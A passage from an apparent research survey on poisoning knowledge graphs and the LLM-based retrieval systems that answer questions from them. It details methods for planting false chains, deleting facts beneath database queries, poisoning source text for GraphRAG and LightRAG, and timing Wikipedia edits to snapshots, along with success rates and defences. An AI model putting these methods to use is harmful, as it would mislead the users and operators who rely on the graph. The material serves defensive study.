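Xie, Gong and colleagues (2023) ran the test closest to multi-hop poisoning in *Logic Diffusion for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*. They mixed facts from NELL-995 into FB15k and measured how well GQE and Query2Box answered queries of nine shapes. As a remedy, they added a loss that trains the model to work backwards from an answer to the query's anchors, then blocked queries and training examples that failed this backward check.

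On clean FB15k, Query2Box had an average MRR of 37.9%. The table gives its MRR after mixing, in per cent.

| NELL share | NELL facts in training and test | With added loss | NELL facts in test only | With added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.6 | 36.7 | 25.4 | 35.3 |
| 20% | 25.9 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 34.9 |
| 30% | 21.6 | 34.5 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 40% | 19.6 | 29.9 | 18.4 | 31.8 |
| 50% | 17.3 | 24.6 | 15.6 | 29.4 |

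With NELL facts in both sets, the added loss recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy at shares of up to 30%, but only 35% at a share of 50%. GQE recovered less of its lost accuracy, 74% at best and 19% at a share of 50%.

These figures are weak evidence about poisoning, because the "noise" consists of facts from another graph, most of which may well be true. Query2Box can learn from them, since it scores 22.9% when it trains and tests on NELL-995 alone. The model also did worse when the NELL facts appeared only in the test set; at a share of 10%, adding them to the training set raised MRR from 25.4% to 32.6%. False training triples should lower MRR.

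Much of the decline probably comes from test queries about NELL, the unfamiliar graph. If half the queries were about NELL and the model failed them all, while answering Freebase queries as well as before, its MRR would be 19.0%, close to the measured 17.3%. Part of the recovery may therefore come from blocking the NELL queries.

The results by query shape also show no sign that errors build up along a chain. With 20% NELL facts in both sets, Query2Box lost 32% of its MRR on one-hop queries, 27% on two-hop queries and 15% on three-hop queries. A proper test would add false Freebase triples to the training set and keep the test queries unchanged.

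### Damage per false triple

Random errors do a lot of damage in total but very little to any one prediction. In the test by Xie, Liu and colleagues, 46,408 false triples pushed about 5,800 of 118,142 correct answers out of TransE's top ten, or about one answer for every eight false triples. On average, each false triple raised a given answer's chance of dropping out by about one in a million.

The 2019 attack by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used the same model and graph. Adding eight chosen triples per target lowered Hits@10 by 0.04 more than adding eight random ones near the target. The extra loss was 0.005 per triple, several thousand times the effect of a random error elsewhere in the graph. This comparison is rough because the two studies trained TransE differently and the attack experiment had only 100 targets. Most of the difference may also come from placing the triples near the target,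 since random additions there did damage too.

Chosen changes have a much smaller advantage over random ones when the attacker wants to lower accuracy over the whole graph. In the rule-guided experiments on WN18RR, chosen additions lowered the Hits@10 of TransE, DistMult and ComplEx 2.4 to 4 times as much as the same number of random additions did.

Planted triples can also reinforce one another, while random errors partly cancel. Under the simplified TransE loss, nine false triples that pull an entity equally hard in the same direction have nine times the pull of one. If they pull in random directions instead, their combined pull is typically only three times that of one.

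### Planted triples that look plausible

Confidence weights should help while planted triples are a minority of the facts about an entity. Suppose 10 genuine facts imply position 0 on a line and 5 planted ones imply position 1. The unweighted mean is 0.33, so the planted triples fit worse because they are farther from it. If their weight drops to 0.35, the mean moves back to 0.15. With 15 planted triples, the mean starts at 0.6 and the genuine facts fit worse. If the weight of the genuine facts drops to 0.35, the mean moves to 0.81, which is closer to the planted position than it would be without weighting.

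A false triple with the right entity types also passes CKRL's comparison with negative samples easily. CKRL draws these samples from the full list of entities, so (BusyBox, targeted by, Conficker) is mostly compared with nonsense such as (BusyBox, targeted by, credential reset). ROAR's triples have the right types because they follow its rule about entity categories, so they also defeat TransT's type weight.

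Path evidence can help an attacker. Sharma and colleagues explain that MaSS, the attack designed for stealth, plants whole paths that suggest the false fact and chooses entities that suit each relation. If an attacker states that Maria is Italian and also that she was born in Rome, CKRL finds a path from Maria to Italy and assigns more confidence to the false nationality. The agents of Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues have a similar weakness. Their reward depends on the model's own scores, so once the model has learned a planted triple well, keeping it raises the reward.

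Entity descriptions are more promising, provided that the attacker can't edit them. A description of Conficker as a Windows worm counts against the claim that it targets BusyBox, no matter how many planted triples support that claim. But any weighting scheme can also suppress genuine facts that look unusual. Memariani and colleagues found that models often depend on their lowest-scoring triples in sparse graphs, so giving those triples less weight could damage predictions even when no one has attacked the graph.

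## Experiments on question-answering systems that retrieve from the graph

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They look up triples when a question arrives and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. These systems need not learn embeddings of the graph, so they can help separate the damage false triples do through training from the damage they do when the system answers a question. ROAR's false triples could act in either way or both. When a system's trained parts stay fixed, a false triple can act only if the system retrieves and uses it, much as a false link acts when CQD evaluates a query. None of the studies below reports training any part of a system on a poisoned graph, although in some of them a language model built the graph from poisoned text.

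### Completing a false chain

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, inserted triples that complete a misleading chain from the entity in a question to a wrong answer. In their example, a user asks which country *Manchester by the Sea*, which is set in Massachusetts, was filmed in. A false link between Manchester and England creates a path to the answer "United Kingdom". The equivalent in the BusyBox graph is (Mirai, mitigated by, browser update), a false second hop that follows a true first one.

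The attacker can read the graph and add triples to it but can't delete any. They know the question but not its correct answer, and can't see the system's internals. GPT-4 generates five plausible wrong answers, and a language model trained to reason over graphs generates relation paths that should lead to them. The attacker can add up to four triples per wrong answer, or 20 per question, using only entities and relations already in the graph.

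The questions come from two standard test sets built on Freebase. About a third of the 1,628 questions in WebQSP need two hops, and the rest need one. CWQ has 3,531 questions, and about 60% need two or more hops. Each question comes with its own extract of roughly 4,200 triples, so the attack adds less than 0.5%. For comparison, the researchers also inserted 20 triples that join the question's entity to random entities.

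Zhao and colleagues attacked four systems. RoG and GCR retrieve paths, while G-retriever and SubgraphRAG retrieve small subgraphs. All four contain previously trained parts, such as RoG's path planner and the small neural network that SubgraphRAG uses to score triples. Zhao and colleagues added the false triples only to the extracts for the test questions, and they describe no retraining. The table gives F1 in per cent. F1 combines precision (the share of returned answers that are correct) with recall (the share of correct answers that the system returns).

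| System | WebQSP: clean | Random | Chosen | CWQ: clean | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | – | – | – |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 |

Random triples did little harm on WebQSP, but on CWQ they caused a quarter to almost half as much loss as chosen triples did.

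Much of RoG's loss came from giving extra wrong answers rather than missing right ones. On WebQSP, its precision fell from 74.0% to 34.2%, while its recall fell only from 76.1% to 63.9%. It returned exactly the right set of answers for 8.9% of questions, down from 45.8%, but still gave at least one right answer for 75.6%, down from 85.9%. One of the attacker's answers came first in 43% of cases, compared with 14% to 29% for the other systems.

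RoG may have done worst because the model that suggested relation paths to the attacker is the same one that RoG uses to plan its searches, so the false chains lay where RoG was likely to search. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the result to RoG's use of a graph-trained model to write its answers, whereas GCR leaves the final choice to a general-purpose model. But they also tested RoG's retrieved paths with GPT-3.5, the model that makes GCR's final choice. F1 still fell by 36%, compared with 10% for GCR, so most of the difference must arise before the last step.

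Retrieval was the weaker stage in RoG and SubgraphRAG, the two systems that the researchers examined stage by stage. Both systems retrieved false triples for over 90% of the questions, but their language models did not use all of them. On CWQ, when SubgraphRAG had retrieved a path to one of the attacker's answers, it gave such an answer only about half the time.

One of their cases shows both stages. The question is which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post. Before the attack, RoG followed a path from Bachelet to Chile to Spanish. After the attack, it retrieved seven paths, and only one led to Spanish. Five of the others followed the true link to Chile and then a false one, such as from Chile to Italian. None of these false triples contains an entity named in the question. RoG answered with Italian, German, French and Spanish, in that order,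 and left out Dutch and Portuguese, which it had also retrieved.

The paper also claims that language models that reason better over graphs are more sensitive to poisoning, but the evidence for this is weak. With RoG's retrieval held constant, the graph-trained model lost 46% of its F1 and GPT-4 lost 39%, but Llama 2, the weakest of the six models on clean data, lost 44%. Even after the attack, the graph-trained model had the highest F1.

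### Deleting facts beneath a database query

Deletions have a different effect on a system that answers questions by running a database query. *LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) attacked MST5, which translates a question into SPARQL, the standard query language for such graphs, and runs the query. The translator was left unchanged, so no part of the system was trained on the altered graph. For each question, the attacker deleted a few triples containing the correct answer and a relation used in the query. The attack counted as a success only if the system then gave a different answer. The table shows the success rate, in per cent, over 208 questions.

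| Graph | 3 deletions | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 30.9 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Wikidata | 9.8 | 5.6 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If empty answers also count, the rates rise to about 70% on DBpedia and 60% on Wikidata. The decline beyond seven deletions occurs because heavier deletion mostly left the system with nothing to return. The system gave wrong answers less often on Wikidata, which Pokharel and colleagues attribute mainly to Wikidata's greater redundancy.

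Most of the successes were on complex questions, which rank entities, impose several conditions or follow indirect relationships. The researchers correctly conclude that a chain fails if an attacker breaks any one of its links, but their definition of success also favours such questions. If someone deletes the length of the longest river, a query for the longest river returns the second-longest. Deleting the only recorded capital of a country makes a query for it return nothing, which doesn't count as a success. The paper gives no success rates by type of question, so readers can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the scoring. An embedding model ranks every entity however little evidence remains, so a deletion that leaves a database with no answer could make an embedding model give a wrong one.

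LogicPoison, an attack presented at ACL 2026, targets the structure that chains depend on. It disrupts hub entities, which many paths run through, and bridging entities, which link the steps of a multi-hop path as Mirai does in the BusyBox question.

### Poisoning the text behind the graph

GraphRAG and LightRAG build their graphs from documents. A general-purpose language model extracts entities and relations from the text, and the system stores them as a graph with written descriptions. An attacker can therefore plant false links by adding or changing text, without editing the graph directly. This exposes the whole construction process to attack, but neither system trains a model on the resulting graph.

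Small changes to the text can have large effects on the graph. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), an attack on LightRAG left a Jaccard similarity of 0.079 between the edges of the clean and poisoned graphs, meaning that fewer than 8% of the edges found in either graph appeared in both. Some of this difference may not be due to the poison, because language models don't always extract the same facts from the same text. Comparing two graphs extracted from the clean text would help show how much.

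*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) introduces GRAGPoison, an attack that exploits links shared by several questions. For example, "What mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox?" and "Who wrote the malware that targets BusyBox?" both depend on the link from BusyBox to Mirai, so a competing link to other malware can lead to wrong answers to both. The attack in *KEPo* (2026) presents false facts as updates to facts already in the graph. Its success rates were roughly 57% to 76% when the system searched around particular entities and 42% to 58% when it searched the graph's broader themes.

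Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), found much lower rates. It tested LightRAG on official guidance to the UK building regulations, from which LightRAG extracted a graph of 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. LightRAG also used embeddings, but these came from a ready-made text model that the experiment left unchanged. Most of the benchmark's 150 questions ask for a specific value, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

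The thesis compares two attacks, each using five false passages per question. The text-level attack puts the question into each passage so that a search will find the passage. The graph-level attack follows GRAGPoison and attaches a competing relation to an entity that occurs in more than one part of the regulations. An attack counted as successful if, in at least two of three runs, the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal.

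The thesis's prediction, registered before the first attack, was that poisoning the graph through shared relations would succeed more often than text-level poisoning. The graph attack succeeded on 22 of the 150 targets and the text attack on 33. Twenty targets were vulnerable only to the text attack and nine only to the graph attack. These results count against the prediction but don't firmly establish the opposite, because the text attack's advantage (one-sided p = 0.031) isn't significant after correction for the study's seven main tests.

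The thesis tested a weaker attack on shared relations than GRAGPoison, so its results don't show that such relations are a poor target in general. It gave each question its own five passages, so the graph attack gained nothing from GRAGPoison's main efficiency, which is using one poisoned link for several questions. It also left out the claim that the false relation is more recent, although it cites this claim as the most influential part of the text GRAGPoison uses to make the relation plausible. Leaving it out made the comparison between layers cleaner but weakened the attack. On the 60 targets whose attacked entity was shared with another target, the gap was only 11 successes to 9, too few to show whether sharing helps.

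The scoring may explain part of the gap between the thesis's results and the 89.2% success rate that He cites for GRAGPoison. In three further cases in the thesis, a planted fake amendment changed one value, and all 18 answers repeated the false value as current law. None counted as a success, because the answers also quoted the original value, describing it as superseded. In the main tests, the correct value was missing from about 60% of answers after the text attack and about half after the graph attack. The attacker's value replaced it far less often.

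Again, the system retrieved false passages more often than the language model repeated them in its answers. With one false passage per question, LightRAG cited that passage every time, but the attacker's value replaced the correct one in only 11% to 16% of answers. With five false passages per question, this rose to 22% to 27%. The text attack also lowered accuracy when LightRAG searched only the passages and not the graph, from 92% on clean data to 71% on 75 targeted questions.

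The thesis by He also tested defences against the graph-level attack. One compared numbers in the graph with a table of official values and removed relations that contradicted them. It made no measurable difference: the attack succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 15.7% without the defence. This was partly because the false passages disputed where a rule applied rather than its number. Another defence checked each answer against the evidence it cited. It reduced the attack's success rate to 4.6%, but did so by refusing to answer 72% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell from 90% to 15%.

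Filtering out passages from unregistered documents worked much better, cutting the attack's success rate to 2.3% with no refusals. None of the answers in the remaining successful attacks cited a false passage, but for two of these questions, a record of the full prompt showed the false claim in the graph's descriptions. LightRAG merges these descriptions from several documents without recording which document supplied which statement, so blocking a document when a question is asked does not remove its claims from the descriptions.

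### Which findings apply to embedding models

The Bachelet case applies most directly to models that search link by link. CQD would follow the same false second hop if training gave that hop a high enough score. CQD-Hybrid is even more similar to the systems tested here because it treats every recorded link as true. Query2Box and GQE do not look up triples when they answer, so a false triple can affect them only through training, and these experiments provide no evidence about that effect.

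Attacks on shared links partly carry over to embedding models such as GQE, because a link that lies on many paths can also appear in many training queries. A hub entity can be a weak point for retrieval because many paths cross it, but its embedding can be hard to shift with poisoned training data because it has many genuine triples.

The success rates in these experiments don't transfer to embedding models. A language model has knowledge from its own training and can reject a false triple that conflicts with it, as RoG may have done with Dutch and Portuguese, but link predictors such as TransE and ComplEx are trained only on triples. Retrieval systems can also return true and false answers together, whereas link predictors rank answers, so a false answer that rises pushes others down.

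After seven deletions per target, MST5 still had an F1 of 0.98 on questions that Pokharel and colleagues had not targeted, which is unsurprising when a query uses only the triples it matches. These small side effects do not carry over to embedding models, where an edit can also affect answers to questions whose paths don't include the edited triple.

Embedding models have a problem closely similar to the leak through LightRAG's descriptions. Like those descriptions, a trained vector combines many facts without recording which triples affected it. Deleting a false triple from the graph after training does not change the vector, so the defender has to remove the triple before training or retrain the model.

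## Observations of real graphs: how false facts enter and what stops them

To remove false triples before training, a defender needs to know how common they are and how they enter the graph. In audits of public graphs, human reviewers have judged between 1% and 26% of the sampled facts to be wrong. Most of these errors are probably accidents, but an attacker can use the same routes: public editing, text that a program turns into triples, and datasets copied from elsewhere.

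### Measured error rates

The highest reported error rate is for NELL (Never-Ending Language Learner), a program at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024), NELL extracted facts from the web every day from January 2010 to September 2018. Niu and colleagues repeat the claim that 26% of its facts, about 600,000, are wrong. They cite *Contrastive Knowledge Graph Error Detection* (2022), but the percentage matches a much older measurement from NELL's first 67 days.

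In that time NELL collected 242,453 "beliefs". *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports that human judges checked 100 random beliefs from each third of the run and found 90%, 71% and 57% of them correct, a weighted average of 74%. With 300 beliefs checked, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

The figure of 600,000 doesn't fit this graph, since 26% of 242,453 is only about 63,000. It would require a graph of about 2.3 million triples, so the 2022 paper seems to have applied the old rate to a later version of NELL. The rate changed so much in the first 67 days that there is little reason to think it stayed the same for so long afterward.

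The 26% is also weak evidence about the triples that multi-hop queries follow. About 95% of the beliefs only assign something to a category, for example that *Thrasher* is a magazine. The remaining 5% join two entities by a relation, so the random sample probably contained about 15 of them. In a separate check of seven relations, accuracy varied widely. In the last third of the run, every sampled belief about which team a person coaches was correct, but only 20% of those about product types were.

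Later audits found fewer errors. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) give results for samples of NELL's sports facts and of YAGO2, a graph built from Wikipedia and WordNet. They also checked a film graph of their own. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) give a figure for DBpedia.

| Graph | Facts checked | Judged wrong | Judges | Source |
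|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL, first 67 days | 300 | 26% | Several human judges | Carlson and colleagues |
| NELL, sports facts | 1,860 | 9% | Crowd workers | Gao and colleagues |
| YAGO2 | 1,386 | 1% | Crowd workers | Gao and colleagues |
| Films (IMDb and Wikidata) | 174 | 12%, ±5 points | Human annotators | Gao and colleagues |
| DBpedia | 9,344 | 15% | Lay workers with expert checks | Marchesin and colleagues |

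These samples cover different subjects, and the judges did not all apply the same standard. NELL's judges, for example, accepted facts that had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach. Language models are not yet a good substitute for human judges. Four models estimated the accuracy of the DBpedia sample at between 47% and 72%, compared with 85% based on the human labels. *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024), an earlier DBpedia audit, found that language models instead overestimated accuracy.

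*A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) measured community consensus instead of checking facts against the world, partly by looking at which statements editors had removed. Wikidata held 1.15 billion statements in December 2020, so editors may never have noticed many of the false ones. A planted fact that nobody has noticed would look acceptable by this measure.

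The audits disagree about whether entities with few triples have a higher error rate, which matters because a false triple moves the embeddings of such entities the most. Gao's team found that entities with more triples tend to have a higher share of correct ones. Marchesin's team found a weak correlation in the opposite direction, −0.19 for the NELL sports sample, but this could be an effect of the small number of triples per entity. If every triple has a 91% chance of being correct, an entity with one triple has no errors 91% of the time, while an entity with three has none only 75% of the time.

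A low error rate is no evidence that a graph is free of poison. The 100 false triples that Xi and colleagues planted in the cyber-threat graph make up 0.01% of its facts, so a random audit of 300 facts would have only a 3% chance of including any of them.

### Public editing and the timing of snapshots

Anyone can edit Wikidata. Crescenzi, Fernandez and colleagues (2017) warn in *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* that vandalism there can spread to the search engines and other systems that rely on it. The volume of edits makes full review impractical. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) counts about 80,000 human and 200,000 automated edits a day in February 2016. At 30 seconds each, reviewing one day's human edits alone would take 667 hours, or a full working day for 83 people.

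A false edit matters most if someone copies the graph before editors undo it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attack on Wikipedia that exploits this. Wikipedia periodically publishes a copy of its articles, which others use as training data. The attacker predicts when the copying program will reach a page and changes the page just beforehand. Editors may soon undo the change, but the published copy still contains it.

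The researchers could predict the time of copying to within roughly 30 minutes. They considered planting false edits unethical, so they studied ordinary edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by the wording of the editors' comments and assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it. About 35% of reversions on English Wikipedia came more than 30 minutes after the edit.

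If editors undo malicious changes at the same speed, an attacker who makes an edit 30 minutes before the copy is made has about a 35% chance of getting a false statement into it. With ten such edits, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or about 99%, if the outcomes are independent. They are unlikely to be, because an editor who catches one false statement will probably check the account's other edits. On the other hand, the 35% leaves out edits that nobody reverted, and a plausible false fact may last longer than obvious vandalism.

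The same method could poison DBpedia, whose builders extract triples from Wikipedia's infoboxes (the summary tables beside articles). Wikidata also publishes copies of its data, but the Wikipedia figures don't show how quickly Wikidata's editors correct false statements.

Wikipedia contradicts itself fairly often, even without vandalism. The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, reports an estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English edition contradict another fact there. This figure does not include false facts that no other statement contradicts.

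### False and misread text

A program that extracts triples from text can add false facts to a graph by misreading a true sentence or by accurately extracting a false claim. NELL did both, and its early errors produced more errors. For example, it had classified "cookies" as a baked good, so sentences about web browsers led it to treat the phrase "are enabled in" as a sign that the preceding noun was a baked good. It then proposed "persistent cookies" as a baked good. A second component, which classifies phrases by features such as their endings, gave the same label, and NELL accepted the result. NELL never removed a belief once it had accepted it.

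Web spam also got into NELL. Carlson and colleagues found that pages advertising online casinos had filled the category of card games with phrases such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". In the last third of the run, NELL accepted 2,472 new card games, and none of the 25 that the judges sampled were correct. The spammers were presumably trying to influence search engines rather than NELL.

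NELL's acceptance rule shows how little text a deliberate attack might need. The component that reads free text gave a candidate fact the probability

1 − 0.5ᶜ,

where c is the number of learned phrase patterns that support the fact. NELL accepted a fact from a single component if its probability exceeded 0.9. Three patterns give 0.875 and four give 0.9375, so pages that repeat the same false claim in four familiar phrasings could be enough. NELL would still check that the entities might belong to the right categories. This check was loose, however, and one of the beliefs it accepted states that Dublin Airport is a city in Ireland.

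Modern extraction programs make fewer reading errors. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which describes a research assistant that builds a graph as it searches, examined 6,014 triples extracted by a language model and judged 2.4% of them faulty. In most of these, the source text was related to the claim but did not state it directly. Only 0.65% of all the triples had no basis in the text. These figures measure only whether the source text supports a triple, so a triple copied faithfully from a fabricated article would count as correct.

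*Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024) tested this kind of attack. The researchers built Scorpius, a text generator that writes the abstract of an invented medical paper linking a chosen drug to a chosen disease. They added the abstract to about 3.8 million real papers, built a knowledge graph from the whole collection, and ranked drugs by their relevance to the disease. A single fabricated abstract raised the drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten for 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs tested.

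The test was a proof of concept on the researchers' own graph. A real attacker would also have to get the abstract into a collection that a graph's builders use. The test measured the link between a drug and a disease, which may be only one hop of a multi-hop query, so the result doesn't show how often the final answer would change.

Ordinary errors in medical graphs can be much easier to spot than a fabricated drug claim. *Guiding Graph Embeddings using Path-Ranking Methods for Error Detection innoisy Knowledge Graphs* (2020) gives the example (Denmark, part of, Neurons), which an extraction tool produced from biomedical text. Annotators judged more than 85% of the sampled triples to be wrong, but these were the triples that a model had scored lowest, so the percentage isn't an error rate for the whole graph.

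### Merged datasets

Graph builders often import facts from other graphs, along with any errors in them. DBpedia and YAGO both take facts from Wikipedia, so one false statement there could reach both. Someone merging the two graphs might then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Merging can also create false facts from true ones. Gao and colleagues point out that "Michael Jordan" may refer to the basketball player or the computer scientist. If an import program treats them as one person, it attributes the scientist's publications to the player. A check on entity types would not catch this error, because both are people.

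An attacker could publish a dataset that is mostly accurate and useful but contains a few false triples. A security team that imports a list of malware and recommended defences might then acquire the false triple (Mirai, mitigated by, browser update) without anyone editing its graph directly. The volunteers who patrol Wikidata would not see this triple.

### Type and cardinality constraints

Type constraints specify what kinds of entity a relation may join. SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, is a common language for writing them. For the BusyBox graph, a SHACL rule could select every piece of malware, follow its "mitigated by" links and check that each one leads to a defensive measure. The validation program then lists the violations, and the graph's operator decides whether to reject them. Wikidata's equivalent rules, called property constraints, mostly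 produce warnings, and an editor can usually save a statement that violates one.

Such a rule would catch (Mirai, mitigated by, Conficker), because Conficker is malware, but would pass (Mirai, mitigated by, browser update), because a browser update is a defensive measure. Rules like this would stop most of CRIAGE's absurd triples but not ROAR's, which have plausible types.

Many graphs lack the information that type checks need. Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026), in *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, compared the expected and recorded types in about 600,000 DBpedia triples. They labelled a triple invalid if the types conflicted, valid if both ends matched, and possibly valid if some types were missing.

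For the 1,000 entities on a list of articles that every Wikipedia should have, 86% of triples had no type conflict, averaged across subject categories, but only 13% were fully valid. For 1,000 random entities, the averages were 86% and 43%. Most of the uncertain cases arose because DBpedia does not specify which entity types a relation can take. An attacker who chooses such a relation can put an entity of any type at the unspecified end of the triple without causing a type conflict.

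The checks also rejected true facts. For example, they marked the triple placing Parker Dam on the Colorado River as invalid because the relation "river" must have a place as its head, and DBpedia lists Parker Dam as a dam. After Andrade and colleagues corrected some of the definitions, their filter selected triples with 98% precision but kept only about 75% of the good ones. They were choosing facts for automatically written texts, where leaving out a true fact does little harm. Omissions would do more harm to an embedding model, since even random deletions lowered accuracy in the rule-guided experiments.

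The type information may itself be wrong. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) describes classification errors and redundant links between Wikidata's classes. Since anyone can edit these classes too, an attacker could first give an entity a false type and then add a triple that depends on it. *Typing Errors in Factual Knowledge Graphs* (2021) points out that counting entities with incompatible types gives only a lower bound on the number of errors, because compatible types can also be wrong.

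Cardinality constraints limit how many values a relation may have. A rule that each person has one birthplace would flag (Maria, born in, Rome) if the graph already contained (Maria, born in, Athens). It wouldn't show which is false, so an automatic program might delete the true one. If the graph has no birthplace for Maria, as is the case for most people in DBpedia, a false one would pass the check. A cardinality constraint wouldn't catch (Mirai, mitigated by, browser update) either, because malware can have many mitigations.

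### References and edit review

Requiring a reference makes an attacker do more work. On Wikidata, editors can attach sources to a statement. A graph operator who accepts only sourced statements would reject the false triple (Mirai, mitigated by, browser update) if it came without a source. But the attacker can cite a real security report that never mentions browser updates, and the triple will be accepted unless someone reads the report.

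A language model can do part of this reading. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, give a model a passage and have it look there for evidence of a Wikidata statement, without relying on what it already knows. This should expose an irrelevant citation, but it would not expose a web page or medical abstract that the attacker fabricated to support the claim.

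A list of approved sources is stricter. In He's tests on building regulations, excluding unregistered documents worked much better than comparing numbers with official values. The operator also needs to record each triple's source. If a source later proves unreliable, the operator can remove all its triples and retrain the model. A false claim in an approved source would still get through, and the list may exclude good reports about new malware.

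On public graphs, volunteers use edit-risk models to decide which changes to inspect first. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which presents a detector of its own, describes an earlier one, the 2016 Wikidata Vandalism Detector. It was a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and used 47 features of the edit and its author. Researchers chose these features largely by asking the Wikidata community what made an edit suspicious.

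Such a model would probably give a high risk score to an anonymous edit that replaces "credential reset" with an insult. It may score (Mirai, mitigated by, browser update) too low for anyone to check if the account adding it has a long record of useful edits. The training examples also come from vandalism that somebody noticed, so a model may learn little about false facts that editors tend to miss. Edit review cannot catch triples that reach a private graph through text extraction or an imported dataset. Learned detectors that score the triples themselves can cover those routes too.

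### Signed snapshots and comparisons

A versioned snapshot is a dated copy of the graph that nobody changes afterwards. The publisher can sign it by computing a short code (a hash) from the whole file and protecting the hash with a private key. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and check it against the signature. The check fails if someone has added (Mirai, mitigated by, browser update) to the file since its publication, but succeeds if the triple was already in the graph when the publisher signed it. Signatures therefore don't protect against vandalism timed to coincide with the snapshot.

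Comparing a new snapshot with the previous one reveals every change, including deletions. This matters because deletions did the most damage in many of the single-link experiments, and most other controls inspect only the triples that are present. Suppose an attacker deletes (Mirai, mitigated by, credential reset). The deletion violates no type rule, and it violates a rule requiring at least one mitigation only if Mirai had no others. Comparing the snapshots would still show that the triple is missing.

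It also greatly reduces the work of human review. Marchesin and colleagues assume that an annotator needs 45 seconds to identify an entity and 25 seconds to check each fact about it. At that speed, checking the whole cyber-threat graph would take about 9,100 hours, while checking 100 new triples about 100 different entities would take less than two. Security facts may well take longer to check, but the ratio should be similar.

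Wikidata changes so fast that even the list of changes is too long to read. The operator could sort the list by the share of each entity's triples that are new, which would put an obscure piece of malware that had suddenly gained several mitigations near the top. An attacker could avoid standing out by adding a few triples at a time or by choosing well-documented entities, though their embeddings are harder to shift.

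A waiting period would help when a snapshot is taken before a false edit is undone. If the operator trains only on triples that appear in two consecutive weekly snapshots, a false edit that Wikidata's editors undo within a few hours never reaches the model. The false triple (Mirai, mitigated by, browser update) would still get through if nobody questioned it for a week. The delay also holds back genuine new facts, which is a drawback for analysts dealing with a current attack. If a triple disappeared from one snapshot, the operator would have to keep it in the training data until it was also missing from the next.

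### Documented attacks

None of the studies described here traces a malicious edit to a wrong answer from a deployed embedding model. The casino spam in NELL comes closest because it was manipulative text that entered a real graph, but the study doesn't trace it to an embedding model or an answer.

Such a case would be hard to document even if it had happened. An investigator would need the exact training snapshot and would have to retrain the model without the suspect triple. Méroué and colleagues found that retraining alone changes many top answers, so a changed answer might have nothing to do with the triple. The investigator would therefore have to train several models with the triple and several without it, and operators probably rarely do this after one wrong answer.

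## Tests of detectors that screen triples before training

Schema rules and lists of approved sources let through a false triple such as (Mirai, mitigated by, browser update) if its entities have the right types and it comes from an accepted source. A learned detector instead scores the plausibility of every triple by comparing it with the rest of the graph. The operator then deletes the lowest-scoring triples or sends them to a reviewer before training the embedding model.

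### How detectors score a triple

An embedding model can itself serve as a detector, since it already measures how well a triple fits. Jia, Xiang and Chen (2019), in *Triple Trustworthiness Measurement for Knowledge Graph*, turn the TransE distance E = ‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖ into a probability that the triple is true:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(δᵣ − E))).

P is 0.5 at distance δᵣ, and λ sets how sharply P changes around that distance. For each relation, the researchers choose the δᵣ that classifies labelled validation triples most accurately.

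In the toy space, BusyBox and "targeted by" lead to the point (4, 1). With δᵣ = 1 and λ = 4, Mirai, which is 0.5 units from that point, gets a probability of 0.88. An entity 4 units away, which might be a mitigation, gets practically zero. Conficker, at (4.8, 1), is 0.8 units away and gets 0.69, so the false triple (BusyBox, targeted by, Conficker) passes a cut-off of 0.5.

Jia and colleagues add two kinds of evidence from the graph. The first is how closely the head and tail are associated. The program places one unit of "resource" at the head, lets it flow along the edges with a 15% chance of jumping to a random entity at each step, and measures how much reaches the tail. The second is the paths from head to tail. The program keeps the three that most resemble the triple in their relations and entities. For example, a path from Bin Laden through Riyadh, his city of birth, to Saudi Arabia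 supports the claim that he was Saudi. A small neural network then combines the three scores.

PaTyBRED relies mainly on paths. It selects informative ones for each relation, and a random forest uses them to give each triple a confidence between 0 and 1. *Guiding Graph Embeddings using Path-Ranking Methods for Error Detection* (Bougiatiotis, Fasoulis and colleagues, 2020) uses this confidence to train a TransE model that gives less weight to doubtful triples. The method, PRGE, multiplies each triple's loss by the fifth power of its confidence, so a triple with confidence 0.9 keeps 59% of its weight and one with 0.5 keeps 3%. Each triple's distance in the resulting embedding is its error score.

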